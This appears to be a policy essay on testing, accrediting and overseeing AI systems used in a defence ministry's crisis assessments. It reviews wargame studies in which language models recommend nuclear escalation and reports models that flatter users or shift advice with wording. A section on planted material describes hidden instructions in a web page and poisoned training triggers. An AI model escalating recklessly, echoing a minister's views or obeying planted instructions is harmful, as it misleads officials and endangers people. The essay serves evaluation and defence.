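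Past crises are hard to use as tests because the model's training data may include how they ended. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a set of Napoleonic wargames with AI players in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the game. A model could likewise appear to predict a real invasion by repeating what it learned in training. Testers can use events that happened after the training data ends, or change an old case until the historical ending no longer fits. An even better test is a silent trial, in which the system answers the ministry's current questions for some months and only the testers see the answers.

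The system should fail the test if analysts make more serious errors with it than without it. It should also fail if it regularly misses the one report that would have changed the judgment, however much time it saves.

### Calibration

If a system gives a 70 per cent chance to each of a hundred events, about 70 of them should happen. Testers can measure this with the Brier score. For each forecast, they take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average of those squares, and lower is better. Someone who answers "50 per cent" to everything scores 0.25.

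Suppose the system gives every event a 90 per cent probability and the events happen 70 per cent of the time. Its score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², which is also 0.25. It is right more often than a coin toss, but its overconfidence cancels the benefit. If it had given every event a 70 per cent probability, it would have scored 0.21.

Small samples limit what this test can show. If a perfectly calibrated system gives each of 50 events an 80 per cent chance, the number that happen could range from about 34 to 46 by luck. A ministry can get hundreds of results on small questions, such as whether a regiment will move by Friday, but it will never have hundreds of invasions to test the system on. The ministry may have to record that the system is well calibrated on troop movements but untested on decisions to attack.

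If a system's stated confidence is much higher than its accuracy in testing, or unrelated to it, the system should not be allowed to give probabilities, though it may still be good enough to find documents.

### Stability when the question changes

An analyst who asks a system a question once cannot tell whether it would give the same answer again. Testers can check its consistency by repeating the question, rewording it, shuffling the answer options and translating it.

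CSIS and the company Scale AI have run a large test of this kind. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. They varied the states in the scenarios and added sentences to some, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each model every prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

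A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43 per cent of the time, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 1, which makes the answers considerably random, and shuffled the options each time, though their order had only small effects. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

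The language of a prompt can change a model's advice by more than chance would explain. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a fictional nuclear power on the last move of a contest with a non-nuclear state. The test covered three scenarios and four languages, with 30 runs of each combination. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When its side was already winning, it recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs, but this rose to 93 per cent when Touchent added an instruction to do all the reasoning in English. Few people drafting a prompt would expect that instruction to matter. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

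Some changes to a test scenario should alter the advice. Jensen and colleagues found that the models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The two states have different forces and doctrines, so the gap may be partly justified. Testers need to decide in advance which changes should affect the advice.

For the irrelevant ones, a system fails if its answers cross a line the ministry has marked, such as the line between using force and not using it, more often than a limit set beforehand. Jensen and colleagues do not propose a limit. It should be very low for advice on force, and on their figures most models would fail. If a model fails, the ministry could ask it the question 50 times and show analysts the whole spread of answers. An unstable model can still be a useful source of options, as long as nobody treats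 a single answer as representative.

### Missing, old and planted material

Testers should next take a case that the system handles well and weaken the evidence. They might remove the only report on fuel deliveries, or swap yesterday's satellite image for one from three weeks ago. The system should point out the gap or the date, and its confidence should fall. If it is just as confident in the same conclusion without the supporting evidence, the ministry should not use the system for assessment.

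An enemy may also plant material for the system to read. The simplest method is a forged report, such as a fake intercept about cancelled leave. Forgeries fool people too, so a fair test compares how often the system accepts them with how often the current staff would. A document can also carry hidden instructions, such as a line in a web page telling any AI that reads it to ignore reports about fuel. If such a line changes what the system does, the system should not be used, because an enemy who finds this weakness can exploit it on the day of the attack, whereas ordinary errors occur at random.

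The hardest case is poisoned training data, which can leave a model behaving normally until a particular word or image appears. Testers are unlikely to find a trigger they do not know about, so the ministry has to rely on knowing where the model and its data came from and on controlling who can alter them. According to Legis1, section 1512 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026 gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for its AI systems that covers data poisoning. The crisis simulations described below did not involve forged reports or hidden instructions, so they did not test this danger.

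### Flattery and deadlines

Language models tend to agree with the person they are talking to, partly because their training rewards answers that people like. In a ministry this could be worse than an ordinary error, because the minister would hear their own opinion back and mistake it for independent support.

Testers should ask the system one question in three versions with identical evidence. In one the minister thinks the army is bluffing, in another the minister is sure it will attack, and in the third the minister has expressed no view. The system fails if its estimate changes more with the minister's opinion than it does when testers repeat the same version. Testers should also argue with the system. It should keep its estimate when they merely insist that it is wrong, and change it when they supply a relevant new fact. They need to check both, because a system that never changed its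 estimate would also withstand insistence.

The crisis studies offer only indirect evidence on whether models flatter their users. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some scenarios saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. With these additions, the share of nuclear choices rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. Because the added sentences described the situation as well as suggesting an answer, the result cannot be attributed to flattery alone.

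Deadlines for delivering advice and deadlines in the crisis itself need separate tests. A paper being due at noon gives the system no new information about the enemy, so if that deadline makes its advice more forceful or removes caveats, that should block use. But if an ally will run out of ammunition on Friday, waiting until Saturday is no longer an option, and the right advice may well change. Testers then have to judge whether the advice changed for a good reason, and the best-known crisis simulation shows how hard that can be.

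### Language models in simulated crises

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five models in a simulated game. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which repeated part of the experiment, describes how it worked. One model played eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that scored from −2 for steps towards peace to 60 for nuclear escalation. Rivera's team ran each model ten times in each of three starting situations. All five models escalated, and the worst was the only one that had not been trained on human feedback. Except for GPT-4, the models did little to de-escalate even when a game began without a crisis. People in similar games tend to be more cautious.

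The other 2024 study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, gave a scenario of a crisis between the United States and China to national security experts and to models simulating them. Touchent quotes its finding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and that changes in the scenario affected them significantly. Most of the later work lacks this comparison with people.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, with tactical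 nuclear use starting at 450, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the scores. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), and threats of strategic nuclear attack occurred in 76 per cent. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available.

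GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, and its escalation typically peaked at 175, a low level of nuclear posturing. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight and typically peaked at 900. Its rivals' forecasts failed when accuracy mattered most. In two games, Gemini's last assessment cited GPT-5.2's habit of backing down and predicted a smaller move than GPT-5.2 made. A forecaster that is accurate on average can still miss the turn that decides the crisis, so testers should score such turns separately.

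Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, which makes their effect hard to isolate. Escalating on the last turn also makes strategic sense for a player who is about to lose, because the game ends before the consequences arrive.

The treatment of accidents is a more serious flaw. The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps more severe, but never with a milder one. In *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on LessWrong, a critic counts 46 such accidents. Three players reached all-out nuclear war, two of them because an accident escalated a less severe action chosen by GPT-5.2. The critic also points out that nuclear strikes on military facilities, or anything worse, made up at most 11 per cent of any model's actions, a much less alarming figure than the 95 per cent of games from the same tournament.

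Nobody seems to have published a full replication of Payne's experiment. The closest experiment is by League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They gave two nuclear-armed AI players a border dispute and let them set their own aims. The players avoided war, both then and when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Unlike in Payne's design, the players could also write their own moves instead of picking from a list, so the experiment does not show which difference kept the first two versions peaceful.

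### From games to real advice

GPT-5.2 took part in three of the 2026 studies, which makes it possible to compare them.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 was doing | Rules | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Leading a nuclear power for many turns | Escalation gained territory | In 64 per cent of its games |
| Touchent | Advising a nuclear power on its final move | A launch won outright, with no retaliation | In 93 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on scenario and language |
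| Jensen and colleagues | Advising a real state on one decision | No score and no winner | In under 2 per cent of answers |

Payne's figure is not directly comparable with the others because a long game offers many chances to use a weapon. But Touchent and Jensen's team each counted single answers, and GPT-5.2 escalated almost always in one study and almost never in the other, so no single number describes how escalatory it is.

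Much of the difference probably comes from the rules. Touchent made launching the winning move and told the models that their leaders expected to win, so a model that launched may simply have been playing well. The options offered also matter. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven earlier models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time when the only choices were force or no force, but it mostly chose a threat of force when that was also an option. A real adviser can always suggest something that is not on the list. In the nuclear benchmark, models that could answer "none of the above" did so in 12 of 64 escalation cases.

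Small changes to the instructions can also make a model escalate much less. Elbaum and Panter ran Rivera's game on a small model, Mistral 7B, ten times for each variation. Adding a request of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 2.76. Lowering the temperature almost to zero cut it to 3.33. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results are encouraging for efforts to control escalation, but they cover only one model, and every version still escalated over the 14 days. The experiment also shows that instructions can shift a model's behavior in the direction their writer chooses, so they reduce escalation only if the writer wants restraint.

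Payne had the models play leaders rather than advise them. He described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk, so some of the recklessness may have come from playing the role well. That objection does not apply to Touchent or to the CSIS benchmarks, where the models gave advice. However, several models refused to answer Touchent's direct question about a nuclear strike, and he had to present the task as a board game. A ministry might meet the same refusals during a crisis, so it should test for them beforehand.

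The main difficulty is that nobody has an agreed set of correct answers for grading a model's advice. A model that always advised surrender would do very well on a test that measured only whether it avoided escalation. Elbaum and Panter concede that their game does not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, and neither CSIS benchmark has correct answers or a human comparison. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), two specialists in nuclear wargaming argue that games between models reveal something about models but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. That limitation matters little to a tester, who wants to learn about the model.

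The usual reply to these criticisms is that sensitivity to such details is itself a finding. If one sentence about goals or language can change the advice from restraint to attack, a minister should know that before reading it. This is a fair point, because real officials will not word their questions as carefully as experimenters do, and in a crisis they will often mention goals, deadlines and threats to national survival. But this sensitivity is evidence that the advice is unstable, and does not support the main claim that AI is bloodthirsty. It gives a ministry a reason to test its own system with the questions its staff would ask.

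Knowing why models escalate would also help, because the remedy depends on the cause. Panda and Reddie blame the training text, which contains much more about threats and resolve than about how to back down or accept defeat. League and Dawson suspect the goals that experimenters set. If they are right, staff can fix much of the problem by rewording tasks, whereas only the supplier can fix a problem that comes from the training text. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with a single fixed model, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately, which a defence ministry could easily afford.

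### Who tests and accredits

A separate team with the authority to refuse should decide whether to approve the system. The supplier knows the model best and the office that requested the system knows the work, but neither is impartial, because the supplier wants to sell the system and the office wants to keep it.

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) proposes formal accreditation for AI used in British intelligence assessment. The study is by CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned it to examine how assessments that draw on AI should reach senior decision-makers. Accreditation suits that purpose because a minister who cannot inspect a model can still ask whether someone independent has approved it for the kind of question at hand.

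In the United States, Congress has ordered something similar for the armed forces. Section 1533 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, in force since December 2025, requires the defence secretary to set up a team for AI model assessment and oversight (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The team must write a department-wide framework with performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. It is led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, must assess major systems by 2028 and closes by 2030, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation. That officer is also responsible for spreading AI through the department, so the team may find it hard to block a system its chief wants.

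AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* lists deadlines of June 2026 for creating the team and June 2027 for the framework. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the first deadline. Maven passed 100,000 users about nine months before the framework was due. Intelligence agencies have separate duties under the same act. Lawfare reports that each agency must track how effective, safe and lawful its AI systems are, and that the agencies must set risk-based testing standards for common uses.

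Any approval should specify the model version, its instructions and sources, the task, the users, the languages and an end date. Approval for summarising logistics reports does not cover advising on a strike, even if the software is identical.

### Retesting and withdrawal

The ministry should treat a new version of a model as a new system until tests show otherwise, because even closely related models can behave differently. In the 2025 CSIS benchmark, the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended force 26 percentage points more often than the larger one when the options also included a threat. The ministry's contract should stop the supplier from changing the model without notice, and the old version should keep running until the new one has passed its tests. The ministry should also retest when it changes the instructions, adds a major source or gives the tool to a different group of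 users.

Some test questions have to stay secret because future models may train on published ones. Jensen and colleagues withheld most of the 2025 set for this reason. They later published their nuclear scenarios, which helps other researchers but carries that risk. Tests also need enough cases to detect a decline in performance from one version to the next. If serious errors rose from 5 to 10 per cent, testers would need roughly 430 separate cases for each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the increase. Giving both versions the same cases usually reduces that number.

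A crisis may not leave time for the full sequence of tests. If a supplier has to repair a security flaw overnight, the testers can run a short set of the most important cases and approve the repaired version for fewer tasks and only for a few days. The system might resume counting vehicles the next morning but not yet advise on courses of action.

Approval should lapse automatically if the supplier changes the model without permission, if logs show people using it for unapproved work, or if its live forecasts fall outside the calibration limits. If the system follows a planted instruction or makes a serious error that the tests should have caught, it should be suspended the same day, before the investigation is finished. Congress may create a way to collect such cases. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities,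 and a framework for deploying new models rapidly.

A named official needs the power to switch the system off without asking the office that depends on it. That power is of little use if the staff can no longer do the work themselves, so the ministry should rehearse a crisis response without the system at least once a year and time how long the assessment takes.

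## Arranging the order in which analyst and machine judge

In most experiments, people judge better with a machine's help than alone, but the pair does worse than the machine alone. They lack complementarity, which means that a person and a machine together do better than either would alone. Suppose the ministry's model has passed its tests and is slightly better than the analysts at judging whether a regiment will move by Friday. If the ministry shows an analyst the model's answer and lets the analyst decide, the resulting judgment may be less accurate than the model's own. The ministry can do something about this with fairly little effort by changing who judges first and who sees whose answer.

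### Better than the analyst, worse than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

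The result depended on the kind of task. When participants chose between fixed options, the combination of person and machine scored 0.27 below the better of the two alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it scored 0.19 above. That gain could be chance, because only 34 results involved creating, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. In the border crisis, listing possible explanations for the build-up is a creating task, while judging whether the army will attack is a deciding task.

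Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered even more. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people sorting photographs of birds were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who know a subject well also know when to distrust the machine. In over 95 per cent of the systems they studied, the AI advised and a person made the final choice, which is the arrangement most ministries would adopt.

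Newer models have not removed the problem. The 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its 2022–23 studies, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, which gave some hope. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new, and found the same pattern. People with AI scored 0.53 above people alone, but 0.35 below whichever of the two did better alone. That shortfall was measured in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

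Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the experiments make people look worse than they are. Of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis, only ten included conditions in which participants found out whether their answers were right. When participants got both the AI's explanations and the correct answers afterwards, the person and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone, by 0.30. When they got explanations without the correct answers, the pair fell short by 0.31. The 0.30 figure is uncertain, and no experiment deliberately varied feedback. Even if feedback does account for the difference, it would only partly help a ministry, because its analysts learn the outcome months later or never.

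These findings do not transfer neatly to intelligence work. The participants were often students or people recruited online. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 papers on human-AI teams into five types, and they doubt that findings from one type apply to another because the types are so different. The arithmetic behind the shortfall still applies because it holds for any pair of judges.

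### One hundred questions

Suppose an analyst and a model separately answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about troop movements, and the analyst gets 80 right and the model 85. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the questions the analyst gets wrong are no harder for the model than the rest.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Analyst right** | 68 | 12 |
| **Analyst wrong** | 17 | 3 |

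The analyst and the model agree on 71 questions. They are both right on 68 of these and both wrong on 3, and nobody will notice those 3 errors because no disagreement prompts a second look. The team's score therefore depends on the 29 questions on which they disagree. Following the model every time gets 17 of these right, for a total of 85, so the team beats the model only if it picks the right answer on more than 17 of the 29, or 59 per cent. Choosing by coin toss would give a total of about 82, and perfect judgment would give 97.

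*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports that people usually miss that mark. It examined more than 41,000 decisions in ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and reoffending. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person switched to its answer only 34 per cent of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, the person resisted 80 per cent of the time. At those rates, the analyst in the example would switch to the right answer on about 6 of the 17 questions that only the model gets right, and keep the right answer on about 10 of the 12 that only the analyst gets right. The total would be 83 right answers, which is better than the analyst alone and worse than the model alone, as in the meta-analyses. The rates come from other tasks, so the match is only suggestive, but it shows how resisting the AI's advice can seem sensible and still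 lose more right answers than it saves.

In practice, the analyst's and the model's errors are rarely independent. Their judgments may rest on the same forged intercept, or on the same assumption that this year's exercise will resemble last year's. Shared errors make the two judgments differ less often and leave the analyst less to add, even if each is as accurate as it would be with independent errors.

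| Questions both get wrong | Disagreements | Needed to beat the model | Best possible total | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (independent errors) | 29 | More than 17 (59%) | 97 | 96% |
| 10 | 15 | More than 10 (67%) | 90 | 88% |
| 15 (all the model's errors) | 5 | Impossible | 85 | 84% |

The last column matters most for warning. An official who hears that the analyst and the model agree will feel reassured, but in the bottom row their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than the model's answer alone. A ministry can find out which row applies to it by having the analyst and the model answer past questions separately and counting how often both get the same question wrong.

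Totals also give every error the same weight. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may be worth including, even if they lower average accuracy somewhat, when they prevent rare and disastrous mistakes. An analyst who lowers the total from 85 to 83 but stops one false report of an attack is probably worth including. The ministry should count such errors separately before it relies on this argument, because people may not catch them either.

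### Six arrangements

When the **analyst judges first**, they write down an answer, a probability and their main reasons before reading the model's answer, then keep or revise their view. The model should answer without access to the analyst's answer, because it may otherwise just agree. This order protects the analyst's thinking from the model's influence, but it also gives the analyst a position to defend, which helps explain why people so often turned down correct advice. It takes a few minutes longer than unaided work.

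When the **machine judges first**, the analyst starts from its answer and checks it. This is the quickest method but carries the most risk of anchoring, which is the influence of a number or opinion someone has already seen. In an experiment described in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), 312 recruited participants saw an anchoring number either before or after the relevant information. Their estimates moved on average about 51 per cent of the way from the anchor to the truth when the anchor came first, and 68 per cent when it came last. An analyst who approves everything the model proposes will score 85 in the example and contribute nothing, and the file will look the same as if the analyst had checked each answer carefully.

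**Separate judgments** avoid both kinds of anchoring. The analyst and the model answer without seeing each other's work. If they agree, the answer stands. If they disagree, another analyst judges the question afresh, ideally without knowing who said what, and that judgment settles it. Researchers call this a hybrid confirmation tree. If each analyst is right with probability *h*, the model with probability *m*, and all errors are independent, its accuracy is

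*hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*mh*

If the analyst is right 80 per cent of the time and the model 85 per cent, both are right on 68 of 100 questions. Only the analyst is right and the tiebreaker agrees on another 9.6, and only the model is right and the tiebreaker agrees on 13.6, so the tree gets about 91 right in total. A majority vote of three such analysts would get about 90 right. If the third voted only when the first two disagreed, the vote would take 2.3 analysts per question on average, compared with 1.3 for the tree.

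In *Beyond AI advice*, the tree beat the usual arrangement of AI as adviser in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points overall. The gain came from the tiebreakers, who sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time when it was right, about twice as often as people who had to abandon their own answer. They were worse at catching its mistakes, rejecting only 47 per cent of its wrong answers, because people tended to err on the same questions as the AI. At those rates, the total in the example falls from 91 to just under 86, barely above the model alone. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by much the same team, tested the method on six datasets. The tree beat a three-person majority vote in all of them, with 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgments, but never beat the machine. It is therefore a good way to keep people in the judgment with modest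 effort, but not a dependable way to outperform a model that is already better than they are.

The choice of tiebreaker makes a large difference. A tiebreaker who shares all the first analyst's errors will always take that analyst's side, and the total drops back to 80, so someone from another office who uses different sources is more useful than a colleague at the next desk. Because only the disputed cases need a tiebreaker, a ministry can also reserve its best analysts for them.

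With the **machine as challenger**, the analyst drafts a judgment with reasons, the software looks for the strongest case against it and for evidence the draft ignores, and the analyst replies to each point in writing. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) lists this role, which it calls the provocateur, alongside those of peer and coach. Because the software gives no answer of its own, it loosens the analyst's attachment to the draft without offering a replacement. There is little evidence that this improves accuracy. Software told to object will always object, so an objection is a reason to look again but doesn't indicate how likely the draft is to be wrong.

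**Averaging forecasts** works when the answer is a probability. If the analyst forecasts 40 per cent and the model, working separately, gives 70, the ministry records 55. If the regiment does move, the Brier score, on which lower is better, is 0.36 for the analyst, 0.09 for the model and about 0.20 for the average forecast. That is better than 0.225, the mean of the two individual scores. The improvement over that mean always equals the square of half the gap between the forecasts, here 0.15² or 0.0225. The average forecast can therefore never score worse than the mean, but it can score worse than the better of the two forecasts, as it does here. Averaging also hides disagreement, because forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent average to 50, as do two forecasts of 50, and a minister would want to know which had happened.

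**Routing** sends each kind of question to either the analyst or the model, depending on which is better at it. Suppose half the 100 questions concern logistics and half concern intentions. The model is right on 95 per cent of the logistics questions and 75 per cent of the intentions questions, while the analyst is right on 70 and 90 per cent. Their overall scores are still 85 and 80. Sending logistics to the model and intentions to the analyst raises the total to between 92 and 93, with only one judgment per question. However, it is hard to know the scores for each kind of question. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could be due to chance.

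Staff also can't rely on their impressions of who is good at what. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people commanded a carrier group in a naval game, with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence. Players saw the result only after a series of moves, and those who did badly often blamed the wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the failure. Results are similarly delayed in crises, so staff should use logged scores to decide how to route work.

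| Arrangement | Anchoring | Time | What the record preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst first | Analyst holds to their own answer | Unaided work plus a short review | The view before and after the advice, and the reason for any change |
| Machine first | Strongest pull towards the machine | Shortest where a person still checks | The machine's answer and the approval, but not what the analyst would have thought |
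| Separate judgments | None before the comparison | Both work at once; delay only when they disagree | Two independent answers and who settled the dispute |
| Machine as challenger | Weakens attachment to the draft | Longest, as the analyst must reply | The objections and the replies |
| Averaged forecasts | None, if both forecast separately | Seconds once both have answered | Both numbers, if staff keep them, but no shared reasoning |
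| Routing | None, since only one partner judges | Shortest overall | One answer, with nothing to compare it to |

Turchi and colleagues note that when a person and a machine reach a decision through a long exchange, it is hard to trace who contributed what. A free-flowing chat is the worst case, because each side's later statements respond to the other's earlier ones. It is easy to record time-stamped answers from both before the analyst and the machine interact, but those answers can't be reconstructed afterwards. Without them, a ministry cannot learn whether its analysts are adding anything.

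### Forecasts by people, models and both

The best AI systems now forecast geopolitical events about as well as the best people. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a running test that asks for probabilities of events that have not yet happened, as Epoch AI explains. It takes some questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and generates others from databases, including one of armed conflicts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported an earlier round in which the leading model had a Brier score of 0.101, where lower is better, against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters by July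 2026.

Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer new questions. The firm has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' work, but the point is sound, and the institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence, finds that in a different series of contests professionals were ahead of the bots in four consecutive quarterly comparisons, though one of those leads was within the range of chance. The last comparison covered the second quarter of 2025, and several generations of models have come out since.

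A more important criticism for a ministry is that a high score on ForecastBench's market questions may reflect the accuracy of the market price, which the test gives to forecasters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had done worse than they would have by copying that price. Nobody, including the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten it. A ministry that wants to know whether a particular regiment will move by Friday has no market price to use. The test also uses only yes-or-no questions, and *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (Good Judgment) adds that it does not cover the reasons that leaders want along with a number.

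Knowing that people and models perform equally well is not enough to decide whether to combine them. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested adding four fairly small open models, which could not search for news, to existing forecasts on 4,974 questions. The existing forecasts came from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best language model had a Brier score 25 per cent worse than theirs, yet combining the four models' forecasts with the existing ones improved the existing score by 3.35 per cent. The gain was similar on a later set of 1,173 questions, but too uncertain to confirm the result.

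A weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one's forecast if it tends to disagree in the right direction. If *g* is the existing forecast and *f* the model's, the combined forecast is *g* + *λ*(*f* − *g*), where *λ* sets how far to move towards the model. With a market at 70 per cent, a model at 55 and *λ* at 0.2, the result is 67. The best *λ* depends on whether the model tends to be lower than the market when the market is too high and higher when it is too low. If the model's disagreements are unrelated to the market's errors, the best *λ* is zero. In practice the models received a weight of about 0.20 where few people had taken part in the market or crowd and about 0.03 where many had. An analyst's question about an obscure border is more like those with few participants, so a model may have more to add there than on a question that many people follow.

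Here too, the models added about half as much value when they saw the existing forecast before making their own. Tiwari and colleagues also offer a method for dealing with a ministry's shortage of past cases. It sets separate weights for each source of forecasts, but gives them more influence only as results build up. With *n* resolved questions from a source, that source's own record counts for *n*/(*n* + 50) of the weighting and the general record for the rest. A ministry with ten resolved questions on one army would therefore base only a sixth of the weighting on them.

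The confirmation tree gave a less encouraging result on forecasting. Two of the six datasets in that study were geopolitical, and the machine alone did best in both. The tree paired individual people with a machine that beat them, while Tiwari's study added models to forecasts that were already better than the models' own. The methods also differ, because a tree must use one answer or the other, while a weighted average can take a little from a weak source. For probabilities, then, it is usually better to keep the forecasts separate and combine them by a rule fitted to past results.

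### Several copies of one model

If one model is right on 85 questions out of 100, a majority vote of five independent models of that quality would be right on about 97. Five copies of the same model would still be right on about 85, because they have the same training and read the same documents, so they mostly fail on the same questions. Counting their agreement as five separate judgments double-counts the evidence. Copies can also disagree with one another, as in the nuclear benchmark, but that spread measures how unstable the model is. Giving the copies different job titles, such as economist, general and diplomat, changes their vocabulary more reliably than it changes their errors.

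Models from different companies are better, but they may still have learned from much the same text. Vaccaro's team used one company's models to read papers for the 2026 analysis and another's to audit them, and still warned that both might make similar mistakes. A ministry can test two models on past questions to measure how often they are wrong together. If each is wrong 15 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 2 questions in 100. If the figure is nearer 10, the second model adds little independent evidence.

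People still respond to the number of advisers. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five simple AI models, each right 70 per cent of the time, on tasks such as guessing a stranger's income. People decided more accurately with three advisers than with one, but five did no better than three. When the advisers agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting model reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. Tsuchiya and Baba chose the models to differ from case to case, so the gain from three would probably be smaller with copies of one model. The pressure to conform could also be greater, because copies agree more often. An interface that displays five matching answers should show how many different models produced them.

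### Matching the arrangement to the question

A **fast warning** suits the machine-first arrangement because time is short and a person can check a specific claim, such as a column of fuel lorries on a named road. Routing can spare the analyst the routine detections. Because missing an attack is worse than raising a false alarm, the ministry can also adapt the confirmation tree by making the model flag anything even faintly suspicious. An analyst who sees a threat can raise the warning at once, but if the model has flagged a case the analyst would dismiss, a colleague must also review it. This creates many second reviews, so it requires a well-staffed watch office.

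For a **considered assessment**, such as whether the army will attack within a month, there is time for the analysts and the model to produce separate probabilities, each with reasons. The ministry keeps both, combines the numbers if it has enough past results to set the weights, and asks another analyst to examine any large gap. The software then generates objections to the draft before it goes out. If the team is too small to provide another analyst, the next best option is for the analyst to judge before seeing the model's answer, though analysts will need training so that they neither follow the model nor dismiss it by reflex.

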